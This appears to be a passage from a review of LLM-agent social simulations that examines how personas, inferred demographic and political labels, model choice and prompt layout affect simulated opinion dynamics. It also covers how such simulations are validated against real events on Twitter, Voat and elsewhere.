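When the agents were nearly alike, they converged on similar opinions and almost stopped replying to agents on the other side of the divide. Labelling methods that assign a default value when a user's label is uncertain could have a similar effect, because they also make agents more alike. But no one has tested whether uniform demographics have the same effect as uniform personalities. The result from published averages may not represent real society either, since the people who took the test were volunteers.

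The effect of openness also depended on agreeableness. Raising average openness increased the variance of opinion from 0.53 to 1.38 in societies with low average agreeableness, but reduced it from 0.97 to 0.44 in highly agreeable ones. If demographic attributes interact in a similar way, a population with the correct age distribution could still give the wrong result because another attribute is distributed incorrectly.

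Bin Tareaf tested whether these findings carry over to other models. The interaction between openness and agreeableness appeared in three of the four models that passed a check on whether they could play the assigned personalities. It was absent in Qwen2.5 7B, which reacted strongly to the traits but in a different pattern. Bin Tareaf added one part of the check after seeing the results of a model that then failed it. Had that model passed, it would have counted against the interaction. The effects of single traits mostly did not carry over, as their direction in other models matched the main model about as often as expected by chance. The effect of variety held in Qwen2.5 14B but not in the 7B model.

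The results also depended on the topic. When Bin Tareaf repeated the main conditions with six topics instead of two, five non-negligible effects changed direction. Personality influenced opinions about immigration much less than opinions about gun control. Simulating a single debate could therefore make the same population look very sensitive to its composition or hardly sensitive at all, depending on the topic.

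### The same persona in different models

Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a persona does not determine behaviour by itself. They compared ten-agent discussions of electric car subsidies between models, keeping everything else the same. In one condition, they gave five agents strongly worded personas in favour of subsidies, such as a climate scientist who considers them a moral necessity, and five agents strongly worded personas against them. The table shows the standard deviation of opinion after 20 rounds, with and without discussion, and the share of agents still on their assigned side after discussion.

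| Model | Spread without discussion | Spread with discussion | Still on assigned side |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.67 | 0.71 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.58 | 0.39 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 60% |

Committed groups remained divided after discussion when the agents ran on GPT-4.1 but came together when they ran on Claude Opus 5, so a researcher's conclusion would depend on the model. Checking each agent's stance before the discussion would not have revealed this difference, because all five models could hold the assigned positions when the agents were alone.

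The researchers also tested group identity, the closest thing in their study to a party label. They assigned agents to groups according to their starting opinions and had them give more weight to their own group. With GPT-4.1, this increased the spread of opinions from 0.47 to 0.58. With the other five models, the spread stayed level or shrank. When all the agents started neutral, no model's population split into camps. The discussions therefore did not create a division, though the personas and labels could preserve or widen one.

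Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, found an even sharper difference between two small models. They gave 100 agents opinions rather than demographic profiles and placed them in networks with five levels of homophily. The agents debated the Ship of Theseus, a puzzle about whether a ship remains the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. At the start, half strongly agreed that it does and half strongly disagreed.

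With Llama 3.2 3B, opinions shifted towards agreement unless agents had ties only to others with the same starting opinion, and the shift was slower in more segregated networks. With Gemma 3 4B, the population stayed split almost exactly in half for all 100 rounds, whatever the network. Gemma's agents began to change their opinions only when the prompt also described their neighbours' opinions.

In a further test with Llama, Cau and colleagues started with only ten agents in favour, outnumbered nine to one, and told agents what their neighbours thought. The minority view spread through most of the population in every network that had ties between the camps, whereas DeGroot's averaging rule would normally have pulled such a population towards the majority. The model's apparent bias towards agreeing with the statement was strong enough to outweigh the majority's influence. A simulation that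 used this model could therefore show a minority persuading the majority even if its personas and network were perfect.

### When the political label is a guess

The ANES personas used party labels that people had reported themselves. In most simulations of social media, researchers infer the labels from users' posts. Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, using 1,186 X users from the 2024 American election. A classifier labelled at least 50 posts by each user as pro-Democrat, pro-Republican or neutral, and the researchers averaged these labels to classify the user as a Democrat, a Republican or neutral. They then had language models play each user and reply to a political post that the user had answered.

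In one experiment, the models received either the inferred label alone, or the user's nickname, self-description and some earlier posts without the label. With DeepSeek, about 45% of simulated Republicans replied on the user's side when given the label alone, compared with 95% when given earlier posts. But earlier posts also made simulated neutral users more partisan, and the share of their replies that were neutral fell from 71% with the label alone to 13%. Agents with earlier posts also overused partisan hashtags, emojis and hostile language, and the models caricatured users on the right more than those on the left.

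Leaving out the inferred label does not solve the problem, because a model can also exaggerate the politics in a user's posts. A party label also does not always affect agents as strongly as it did in the ANES experiment. Most of the models reacted weakly to it when writing a single reply. The tasks and models differ, so it is hard to say exactly why, but one likely reason is that a reply responds to a particular post, while a choice about whom to follow depends on whether two people seem compatible. Nudo and colleagues also used the same classifier to label the users and to score the agents' replies, so any systematic error in it would affect both.

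Political leaning is therefore risky to infer, because models rely on it most when forming ties, and posts reveal it reliably only for committed partisans with long posting histories. The two-party classifier from the earlier YouGov example would label 436 of every 1,000 users as Republicans, but only 179 of them are Republicans, while 88 are Democrats and 169 belong to neither party.

If the simulator then writes "You are a Republican" into those 436 personas, and the model behaves like GPT-4o mini with full personas, nearly all their ties will be to one another. The 169 users without a party will have almost only Republican contacts, and an equal number of similar people will have almost only Democratic ones. A third of the population, who in reality might carry arguments between the parties, will end up in one party's network because the classifier has no third option.

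Sampling each agent's party from the classifier's probabilities, so that an agent is a Republican in some runs and a Democrat in others, helps less than sampling gender does. The agent is still a partisan in every run, so each simulated network is as divided as before. To represent undecided voters, some personas have to state a mild leaning or none, so the labelling method needs an option for people in the middle. The persona's wording should also be no stronger than the evidence. "You are a strong Republican" may claim more than the user's posts support.

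The effect of a wrong label would also depend on the model. If the label worked like the strongly worded personas on car subsidies, a mislabelled agent in a GPT-4.1 simulation would keep its wrong position throughout, while one in a Claude Opus 5 simulation might well change sides under pressure from the others. Correctly labelled agents would be changing sides too, so this would not amount to correcting the errors. None of these experiments deliberately mislabelled some agents, so the effect of a given error rate on the spread of attitudes remains unmeasured.

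## Simulations compared with real events on social media

Experiments that vary the personas show how much wording affects a simulation, but not whether the simulation resembles real events. To test that, researchers pick a controversy, collect accounts that posted about it, base agents on those accounts, and compare the agents' attitudes over time with those in the real posts.

The real opinion curve is also an estimate. Nobody surveyed the users as the event unfolded, so software scores the stance of their posts. A measured fall in support can mean that people changed their minds, or that opponents began posting and supporters stopped.

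### The wastewater curve

Gao and colleagues built S³ for this kind of test. The system stores each user's attitude to nuclear energy as either positive or negative. A language model sets the starting attitude based on the user's earlier posts and profile, which includes their guessed age, gender and occupation. At each later step, the model updates the attitude based on its current value, the profile, the post history and any new messages.

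The model chose the right starting attitude for 74.3% of users, with an F1 score of 0.834. If this is the ordinary two-category F1, a program that gave every user the more common attitude would have been right for between 65% and 90% of them, so the model may not have beaten it. On changes of attitude, the model was 83.9% accurate, with an F1 of 0.857. By the same calculation, the simple program would have been 50% to 64% accurate, so here the model was clearly better. A program that assumes nobody changes their mind from one step to the next would be a harder comparison, but Gao and colleagues don't report one.

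S³ also simulates how attitudes toward nuclear energy changed after Japan decided to release nuclear wastewater into the sea. In both the real data and the simulation, the share of positive attitudes dropped sharply as the news spread, then slowly rose again. The next table compares how well S³ and five other models predict the spread of opinion. The error is the average squared difference between the real and predicted values.

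| Model | How it works | Error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter | Each user copies a contact | 0.725 | −0.01 |
| DeGroot | Each user averages the contacts' opinions | 5.614 | 0.373 |
| FNN | A plain neural network | 1.150 | 0.629 |
| SINN | A neural network combined with equations for opinion change | 0.163 | 0.892 |
| NDCN | A neural network that learns how a network's state changes | 0.060 | 0.882 |
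| S³ | Language-model agents | 0.182 | 0.858 |

The best of the trained networks had a third of S³'s error. But Gao and colleagues trained the other models on half of the data and S³ on none, so S³ did respectably. We can't read the 0.182 as percentage points. DeGroot's error of 5.614 would be impossible for a share of users, which lies between 0 and 1, so the values must be on some other scale.

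This fit can't be attributed to the demographic labels because there was no run without them. The prompts also contained the user's post history, which may be enough for a model to infer their view of nuclear power.

### Leaders run by a model, followers by a rule

Running a language model for every user is expensive, and a few accounts produce most of what people read. In *Unveiling the Truth and Facilitating Change*, Mou, Wei and Huang (2024) therefore used a language model only for the most prominent users and a formula for everyone else. They simulated three American movements on Twitter: MeToo, the reaction to the Supreme Court's reversal of *Roe v. Wade*, and Black Lives Matter. Zhang and colleagues report the results again in *SOCIOVERSE2*.

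Each replay has 1,000 users, including 300 core users: the 100 who received the most retweets and 200 active accounts connected to them. The core users' personas include a gender and a political leaning, which the researchers inferred from biographies and earlier tweets. They also include the user's level of activity and influence, and a role such as "idea starter" or "amplifier". Each core agent can draw on its user's real tweets from before the event.

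The other 700 are a random sample of people who tweeted during the event. Each is represented only by a number between −1 and 1, so 70% of the simulated population has no demographic profile. The number starts at the attitude expressed in that user's tweets and then changes according to one of five standard rules, some of which let an agent be influenced only by others with similar views. The core users' posts influence the ordinary users, but not the other way round.

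The researchers tuned the rules on one week of each movement and tested them on another, in 14 steps of 12 hours. They also fed in major news when it happened, such as the arrests at protests late in the *Roe* week.

| | MeToo | *Roe v. Wade* | Black Lives Matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the real curve, best rule alone | 0.483 | 0.733 | 0.448 |
| Correlation with the real curve, best hybrid | 0.724 | 0.758 | 0.605 |
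| Error in average attitude, best rule alone | 0.012 | 0.035 | 0.041 |
| Error in average attitude, hybrid with the smallest error | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.002 |

Adding the core users raised the correlation in all 15 combinations of movement and rule. This is encouraging, but the 15 results are far from independent because there are only three real curves. Each curve also has only 14 points. Even if these were independent, a correlation of 0.605 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.11 to 0.86, and the true uncertainty is larger because neighbouring points on a curve resemble each other.

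The best rule also differed between movements, and the researchers chose it by how well it fitted. The rule used in the best hybrid for MeToo gave a correlation of 0.427 for *Roe*, far below the 0.733 that another rule reached without any language model. Someone simulating a new movement would not know in advance which rule to use.

Correlation also ignores how large a change is. Suppose real support goes from 0.60 to 0.50 and back to 0.55, while simulated support goes from 0.60 to 0.20 and back to 0.40. The correlation is exactly 1, although the simulated drop is four times as large. The plots in *SOCIOVERSE2* hide such differences because they rescale every curve to run from 0 to 1. The errors in average attitude are a useful second check, and they are small, but the ordinary users started with the attitudes in their real tweets, so the simulation began with roughly the right attitudes.

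### How 97% accuracy can go with an F1 of 0.34

Zhang and colleagues also report how often the core agents took the same stance (support, neutral or oppose) as the real users. For MeToo, the accuracy was 0.968 and the F1 score was 0.340. Accuracy can be this high with such a low F1 score if F1 is averaged over the three stances, because a rare stance then counts as much as a common one.

If 968 of 1,000 real responses support MeToo, 16 are neutral and 16 oppose it, agents that always express support are right 968 times. For the "support" stance, their precision is 0.968 and their recall is 1, so the F1 is 0.984. They never express a neutral or opposed stance, so the F1 for each of those is 0, and the average of the three is 0.328. The table repeats this calculation for the other movements.

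| | MeToo | *Roe v. Wade* | Black Lives Matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported accuracy | 0.968 | 0.943 | 0.899 |
| Reported F1 | 0.340 | 0.336 | 0.374 |
| F1 from always giving the most common stance, at the same accuracy | 0.328 | 0.324 | 0.316 |

The agents did only slightly better than a program that gives everyone the same stance, so they must have missed most of the people who disagreed with the majority. Those people are few, but a simulation of changing attitudes needs them because they might start an argument or change their minds. The high accuracy is also no evidence that the inferred genders and political leanings helped. If nearly every prominent account that tweets about MeToo supports it, the stance can be predicted from the topic alone.

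### An election, a forum and a march

Three more recent simulations use less data from each account. *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* simulates Twitter discussion of the 2022 Italian election. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* recreates a technology forum on Voat, a now-closed site similar to Reddit. *LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion* (Reji, 2026) models the two weeks after a large anti-immigration march in Dublin in April 2025.

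| | Italian election | Voat forum | Dublin march |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 100 | 50 at first, about 610 over a month | 100 |
| Age | Drawn from platform statistics | Drawn from 18 to 60 | None |
| Politics | Coalition whose politicians the user retweeted most | Four right-of-centre groups in fixed shares | 45% centrist, 25% pro-immigration, 20% far right, 10% media |
| Real data for comparison | Replies and toxicity on Twitter | Activity, network, topics and toxicity on Voat | None |

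In the Italian simulation, the agents' ages and genders are unrelated to the accounts that supplied their politics. Agents also start with their coalition's programme as their opinions, so all supporters of a coalition begin with identical views. The researchers ran eight setups ten times each, for 21 simulated days.

The agents replied to their own coalition roughly as often as real users did. With the smaller of two language models and a feed based on popularity and follower links, the median correlation between simulated and real shares of these replies was 0.85. But each correlation is based on only four data points, one per coalition, so it has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant, and about 91% of the correlations were not significant. The match was weaker for replies between coalitions, with median correlations from 0.17 to 0.40.

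The agents' posts also varied less in tone and toxicity than the real ones and leaned toward neutrality, even though the researchers had picked uncensored models. The agents' toxicity toward their own side differed between coalitions, while real users' was about the same in every coalition.

The researchers compared the agents' opinions with those produced by the Friedkin-Johnsen rule on the same network, not with the opinions of Italian voters. Opinions drifted toward neutral in both simulations, smoothly under the rule and in jumps with the language model. Two models can agree without either resembling the electorate, and a real election campaign seems unlikely to move everyone closer to the middle.

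The Voat researchers checked their simulation more thoroughly, running it 30 times and comparing the runs with 30 separate months of the real forum. Toxicity is a classifier's score from 0 to 1.

| Monthly average | Simulation | Voat |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 610 | 591 |
| Opening posts | 593 | 569 |
| Comments | 904 | 733 |
| Opening posts by the most active 1% of users (median) | 5.1% | 30.4% |
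| Connected users who belong to the network's core | 19.6% | 5.1% |
| Toxicity of opening posts | 0.116 | 0.031 |
| Toxicity of comments | 0.161 | about 0.19 |

The simulated numbers of users and opening posts match the real forum's within the margin of error. But the researchers had set the growth, turnover and posting rates using data from that forum, so these matches are weak evidence about the agents. Similarly, 99.6% of the simulated topics had a counterpart on Voat, but the agents had received links from the forum and a list of technology interests.

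The simulation matched the real forum less well on features the researchers had not set directly. A few very prolific users dominated posting on the real forum, while activity in the simulation was spread much more evenly. The agents also opened discussions with far more hostility than real users did, then replied more mildly. The researchers did not measure attitudes, and they built the personas for "face validity rather than demographic representativeness".

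Reji's simulation uses no real accounts. It draws on Irish and European surveys to set the shares of its four agent types. Each agent has an attitude between −1 (strongly for immigration) and +1 (strongly against). Every day, each agent sees the news and writes a post. A language model scores the post, and a formula combines the score with the agent's previous attitude, its beliefs and the influence of its neighbours.

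This formula pulls extreme agents toward the middle even when nobody disagrees with them. For example, an agent might have an attitude of +1, an openness of 0.5, a post and neighbours that all score +1, and beliefs as hostile to immigration as the scale allows. The next day its attitude is 0.925. If its neighbours' attitudes change by the same amount and its posts keep matching its attitude, its attitude falls to about 0.54 after 15 days. This happens because the formula adds the difference between the agent and its neighbours, which is zero when they agree, whereas DeGroot's rule averages in the neighbours' actual opinions. The simulation is therefore likely to show both camps moderating after the march, whatever happened in Ireland. Reji describes the design but doesn't compare any of its curves with measured attitudes.

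### What an account contains besides its labels

A simulator can take much more from a real account than demographic labels. Mou and colleagues inferred their core users' gender and political leaning from biographies and earlier tweets, and the agents could also draw on those tweets. In such a design, the labels give the model little new evidence. They can add emphasis on gender and politics, along with the labelling model's assumptions about what men, women, liberals and conservatives write.

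Some simulators leave demographics out. *MIDSim* (2026) builds each profile from the user's biography, social ties, activity, interest tags and summaries of past posts. In *Agent-Based Modelling Meets Generative AI in Social Network Simulations*, Ferraro, Galli and colleagues (2024) used a language model to extract personality and interests from the tweets of 100 users (73 Republicans and 27 Democrats) during the 2020 American election. They argued that these traits describe users better than the age, gender and occupation used in S³.

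The agents kept the political leanings of the users they simulated and wrote about the same main subjects. But those subjects were Trump and Biden, whom almost any agent with an opinion on that election would mention. The paper also cites a significant result on a Mann-Whitney test of keyword use as support for the match, but that test looks for differences, so a significant result counts against a match.

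An agent given a person's posting history may still not write like that person. Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2026) tested this in *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, using replies to politicians on X. They either showed a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, examples of a user's earlier replies or trained it on such replies, then compared its new replies with the real ones.

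In English, the correlation between the sentiment of the generated and real replies was 0.39 with examples in the prompt and 0.59 after training. In German, it was 0.07 with examples and 0.25 after training. Larger models may do better, and these users were very active, so there was plenty of material on them. But most simulators only prompt their models, and S³ and the Italian simulation both concern conversations in languages other than English.

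### What a matching curve can show

Very different populations can produce the same curve. Suppose half of a platform's users are under 40, and a scandal reduces support for a policy from 60% to 45%. The next table shows the real platform and two invented simulations of it.

| Support before and after | Under 40 | 40 or over | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real platform | 80% → 50% | 40% → 40% | 60% → 45% |
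| Simulation in which age makes no difference | 60% → 45% | 60% → 45% | 60% → 45% |
| Simulation with every age label wrong | 40% → 40% | 80% → 50% | 60% → 45% |

Both simulations fit the overall curve perfectly, but the second could come from an age classifier that mislabels every user. A researcher who used that simulation to decide which age group to reassure after the scandal would pick the wrong group.

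In *SOCIOVERSE2*, Zhang and colleagues simulated American manufacturing firms to predict the purchasing managers' index, a monthly measure of conditions in industry. Giving every firm the same persona lowered the average error in the index's level from 4.87 to 4.70 points, and removing only the step that weights the firms to match the real mix lowered it to 4.82. Removing the link between each month's estimate and the previous one raised it to 5.91, so continuity from month to month mattered more than who the firms were. The test covered 165 firms over 36 months, not people on a social network. In the same team's consumer confidence study, removing the personas more than doubled the error, so the population does sometimes matter.

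In a shorter version of the Voat simulation, neutral personas cut toxicity by 46.7%, but the number of comments per day and the range of topics changed little. Removing only the agents' politics had little effect even on toxicity. The researchers could not have told these populations apart by activity alone.

Even models with no personas can fit a curve well. Gao and colleagues also compared S³ with two classical models of how news spreads. In one, the independent cascade, each person who hears the news passes it on to each contact with some probability. On both of S³'s topics, nuclear energy and gender discrimination, the classical curves correlated at 0.965 or higher with the real number of people reached. On the wastewater event, the independent cascade had a smaller error than S³ (0.075 against 0.103). Many models will match the number of people who have heard some news, because it can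 only go up and usually levels off.

A simulation can also match real events better without any change in its population of agents. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Introvert*, replayed three Reddit discussions with between 1,425 and 2,047 users each. Their agents drifted too far from neutral and became too alike. The researchers then had the agents reason in steps about social cues, goals and possible responses, and gave them a memory guided by emotion. The error in average attitude fell from 0.108 to 0.052, and the F1 for individual stances rose from 0.626 to 0.745. The error in the spread of attitudes hardly changed, from 0.087 to 0.082. The lower error in the average is not evidence of a more representative sample of Reddit users, because only the agents' reasoning and memory had changed, and the agents were still too alike.

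News events can also produce much of a curve. When a court overturns a famous ruling, attitudes in many groups may shift at once, and the simulator gives the agents that news at the right moment. The language model's training data may even include the outcomes, because the three American movements date from 2017 to 2022 and people have written about them since.

A simulated attitude curve that matches the real one is evidence for the simulated population only to the extent that a wrong population would have failed to match it. None of these replays shuffled the demographic labels among the accounts to see whether the match got worse. A mismatch can still rule models out. In the *Roe* replay, two of the rules moved attitudes in the wrong direction when run without core users, which is a good reason to reject them for that event.

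Separate curves for women and men, or for young and old, would be harder to match by accident. But in most replays, researchers have only inferred labels to sort the real users into these groups, so any men the classifier mistook for women would also count as women in the real curve.

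## How simulated populations are validated, and how inferred labels could be tested

Many simulations of social behaviour are never compared with real events. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 papers in which language-model agents interact to reproduce human social behaviour. In 15 of them the only evidence was subjective, such as raters finding the agents believable or the outcome resembling a familiar pattern like an echo chamber. Another seven relied mainly on such evidence. Some of the raters were language models.

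Larooij and Törnberg apply three criteria to the validation in 35 papers. It must be relevant to the simulation's purpose, it must use human data or a preregistered experiment rather than plausibility alone, and its result must hold over several runs and, where feasible, over changes to important settings. Papers that used human data often failed the first criterion. For example, writing style is easy to measure, but realistic style is almost no evidence that a simulation correctly shows how a feed algorithm changes who interacts with whom. Most papers also reported only a single run. One person classified all the papers, so another reader might have classified some of them differently.

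Cost partly explains the single runs. Larooij and Törnberg priced a simulation of 100 agents over 100 steps at $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model of June 2025 and $100 with GPT-4.1. Trying ten values of each of two settings, ten times each, takes 1,000 runs, which is $5,000 or $100,000. (They print half a million for GPT-4.1, which looks like a slip.)

For simulations of particular groups, they want evidence about those groups, such as whether the agents reproduce known differences between them. They call such work underdeveloped. Their criteria don't cover whether the agents' demographic labels are correct.

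### Right on average, with too little variety

*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 influential papers from 2023 to 2025. Fourteen of them compared their agents with some evidence about people. All 14 checked the average, but only nine checked the variance, and seven of those found that agents varied less than humans.

How much it matters that simulated agents cluster around the average depends on the question. In a model of crowds that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978, each person joins a protest once enough others have joined. If 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the first person joins unprompted, the second follows, and eventually all 100 are protesting. If the person with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, the protest would stop at one person, although the average threshold would rise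 by only 0.01. Agents that cluster around the average can't reliably reproduce either outcome.

Wu and colleagues judged that nine of the 21 papers asked questions of this sort, which need a lot of variety. Four of the nine checked both average and variance, two against observed data and two against published findings only. Gao and colleagues' S³ is among the nine. Its averages matched the real data, but Wu and colleagues found no check of its variance. S³ was also the only one of the 21 papers without a sensitivity analysis.

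That last count seems to contradict Larooij and Törnberg, who found robustness checks rare, but the two reviews cover partly different papers and count different things. Wu and colleagues gave partial credit to nine papers, some of which varied only one thing, such as the prompt or the model. A paper can do that and still run each version only once.

When a simulation gets the average right but shows too little variety, Wu and colleagues advise researchers to claim only qualitative patterns for the population as a whole. Under that advice, a simulation of the wastewater release could support the claim that approval fell and then partly recovered, but not that it fell by 15 points among people over 60, which is the kind of claim demographic labels are meant to make possible.

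### The case for exploratory use

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. They think researchers can already use simulated people, cautiously, for pilot studies, where finding an interesting possibility can matter more than avoiding a false one. Their best evidence is a test on 70 preregistered American experiments, in which they report that GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in average treatment effects after adjusting for measurement error.

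Larooij and Törnberg similarly suggest that these simulations may be most useful early in theorising. So the disagreement is mostly about how soon researchers should use them for more than that.

The argument for exploration, however, assumes that the errors are mainly false alarms, which a later study with real people would catch. Agents that are too alike also produce misses. For example, a simulation with no Republicans who distrust their own party won't lead researchers to study what such people might start. The experiments in that test also measured average effects on separate individuals, not how attitudes spread through a network.

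On demographics, Anthis and colleagues are closer to the sceptics. They warn that a line such as "You are a 40-year old Hispanic man" may steer a model toward text about ethnicity, such as a blog post on race, as well as text by people who fit the description. Training a model to please its users could add to this by rewarding stereotypes. They encourage researchers to look beyond explicit labels and suggest testing text people have already written, such as emails and social media posts. Simulators like S³ and SocioVerse already hold such posts.

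### Robustness audits

A simulated result may also depend on choices that researchers didn't realize they were making. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this with the Prisoner's Dilemma in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*. Two agents play ten rounds, choosing in each to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0.

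Every agent had the same persona, a strategic player who wants the highest payoff, and only its layout varied between a plain paragraph, a bulleted list and a table. With GPT-5.2, agents with the bulleted persona cooperated 76 percentage points less often than agents with the paragraph. The same change in layout shifted cooperation by about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 in DeepSeek V3.2.

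A follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), added a layout test on a small social network. A hundred agents with fixed views on AI regulation read their neighbours' posts for 15 rounds and could post, repost, reply or stay silent. The table gives the largest gap between any two layouts for the game, and the change in assortativity when personas were written as prose instead of bullets for the network. Assortativity measures how far agents stick to their own side, with 0 for random mixing and 1 for complete separation.

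| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the game, percentage points | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Assortativity in the network | 0.194 | 0.002 | 0.035 | 0.023 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was the model most sensitive to layout in the game and the least sensitive in the network, so a model that passes in one setting may fail in another. (DeepSeek's two figures come from different versions of the model.) Layout mattered a lot for GPT-5.2 in both settings. Its agents took the same type of action in 99.7% of cases whichever way the persona was written, but they chose the same person to reply to or repost only 55.1% of the time. The resulting change of 0.194 is larger than the 0.145 that Ye and colleagues got in their earlier paper by replacing the least segregated starting network with the most segregated one.

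Testing agents one at a time would have missed much of this effect. The change of layout shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against four fixed strategies, such as always cooperating. When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, the shift was 75 points, presumably because each defection provoked another. With DeepSeek agents, playing each other slightly reduced the effect.

These personas contained a strategy or a stance, and the tests didn't vary demographics, so it's still unknown whether agents behave differently when "female, 34, teacher" is written as a list or as a sentence. The audit results also differed between papers. In the earlier paper, showing GPT-5.2 agents ten posts instead of five strengthened the clustering, and making agents active more often had no significant effect. In the follow-up it was the other way round.

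Ye and colleagues group what researchers should vary into three levels. The right-hand column applies these levels to a simulator that infers demographics.

| Level | What to vary | With inferred demographics |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Model, persona, beliefs, memory | Guessed, true or missing labels; "Left" or "Democrat" |
| Interaction | Who meets whom, turn order, available actions, interventions | Whether other agents can see the labels |
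| System | Network, feed, size and mix of the population | Ties built from guessed labels; weighting to a census |

They also separate changes to the simulated situation from changes to its wording. If a result depends on how segregated the network is, the researcher has learned something about when it holds, but a result that depends on whether the prompt uses bullet points is an artefact. A result that changes when guessed labels replace true ones is also an artefact, because anyone who uses guessed labels is treating them as stand-ins for the true ones.

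The stronger the claim, the more checks it needs. Suppose a simulation with guessed ages shows a rumour reaching older users late. "Older users may hear rumours late" is an exploratory claim, and Ye and colleagues would require only that it holds when the prompt, random seed and model change. "They hear them late because they have fewer ties" is a claim about mechanism, so the researcher should also vary the personas, memory, network and rules of interaction. "The platform should send corrections to older users last" is a policy claim and needs the most thorough audit. Simulations are already used to support policy claims, and Ye and colleagues cite PolicySim, the sandbox for platform rules, as an example.

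An audit can't show that a simulation is right. A model whose output didn't depend on its personas would pass every test of persona wording, and labelling errors wouldn't affect it either. The scheme also leaves out measurement, which Ye and colleagues treat as a later stage. Using a classifier to sort the *real* users into men and women is part of measurement, so a simulation could pass an audit even if the benchmark was wrong.

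### A measure for each kind of representativeness

Simulations therefore still need to be compared with people, and each meaning of "representative" needs its own comparison. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) reports that simulation platforms compare survey attitudes, economic behaviour, voter turnout and diffusion patterns, among other things, with reality. A simulation can match the overall totals on all of these and still get the groups wrong. The example of the invented town that argued about a driving charge shows what five different measures would detect.

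| What should match | Measure | Result for the town | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals | Gap between real and simulated shares | 0 points | Census table or poll |
| Combinations of traits | Half the sum of the gaps across all combinations | 30 points | Records of individuals |
| Variety within groups | Simulated standard deviation divided by the real one | Not measurable from a yes-or-no question | Individual answers on a scale |
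| Ties | Assortativity by age | 0.6 in reality, about 0 simulated | Links between people whose traits are known |
| Change over time | Average error by age group in a later period | 28 points | Repeated answers from the same people |

Each of the town's four combinations of age and education is off by 15 people. Half of the total error is 30, which is how many of the 100 agents would have to move to another combination to match the town. Small samples inflate this measure. SocioVerse's five election attributes can form 512 combinations, and if these were equally common, a random sample of 1,000 people would still be about 28 points off by chance. Researchers should therefore compare the score with the scores of random samples of real people, or look at two or three traits at a time.

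**Variety.** The share of yes answers to a yes-or-no question determines the standard deviation, so the town has no result for variety. For answers on a scale, a ratio of 1 between the simulated and real standard deviations means that simulated people in a group vary as much as real ones. Raising the model's sampling temperature, which makes its choices more random, can push the ratio toward 1 without making the agents more distinct. Asking every agent the same question twice reveals whether this has happened, because real differences between agents would appear both times.

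**Ties.** Ye and colleagues calculate assortativity as

(share of interactions within groups − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance)

In the town, 80% of real ties stay within an age band, compared with 50% expected by chance, so the score is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Subtracting the share expected by chance matters when one group is much larger than the others, because most ties would then stay within groups even if people connected at random.

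The data for this are the hardest to get, because the researcher must know the traits of both people in a tie. If a random 5% of a platform's users have reported their age, only about one tie in 400 joins two of them. A survey can get around this by asking respondents about their contacts, though respondents may not know much about them.

**Change.** After a month, support for the charge in the real town is 84% among the young and 28% among the old. In the simulation it is 76% for both, so the errors are 8 and 48 points, or 28 on average. Support began at 72% and 40%, so a forecast of no change would be more accurate on average, with an error of 12 points in each group.

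This comparison is meaningful only if researchers set the model up on one period and score it on another that it has never seen. Mou and colleagues tuned on one week of each movement and tested on another. But both Wu and colleagues and Larooij and Törnberg warn that a language model's training data may already cover the events. The test period should therefore fall after the training data end.

### Four versions of the same users

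None of these measures by itself shows whether *guessing* demographics helps. For that, a researcher needs users who have reported their own age, gender and so on, and who also answer survey questions about the issue before and after some event. The researcher then simulates these users four times, keeping the posts, network, news and model the same, and changes only the demographic lines in the personas:

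1. The observed version uses what the users reported.
2. The inferred version uses what a classifier guesses from their posts.
3. The shuffled version gives each user somebody else's reported traits, moved as a complete set, so the mix of people stays right and only the match to the person is lost.
4. The unlabelled version has no demographic lines.

In all four, the researcher groups users by their *reported* traits when scoring the results, which keeps the classifier's mistakes out of the benchmark.

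| If this is true | Errors in the groups' attitude curves, smallest first |
|---|---|
| Labels help, and the guesses are good enough | Observed and inferred equal; unlabelled; shuffled |
| Labels help, but the guesses are too often wrong | Observed; unlabelled; inferred; shuffled |
| Labels only make the agents more varied | Observed, inferred and shuffled equal; unlabelled |
| The posts already contain what the labels add | Observed, inferred and unlabelled equal; shuffled |
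| Labels turn agents into caricatures | Unlabelled; then the rest |
| The model ignores the labels | All equal |

The curve for the whole population is much less useful here. Shuffling the labels leaves the mix of people unchanged, so the observed and shuffled versions could produce the same total even if the labels strongly affect every individual.

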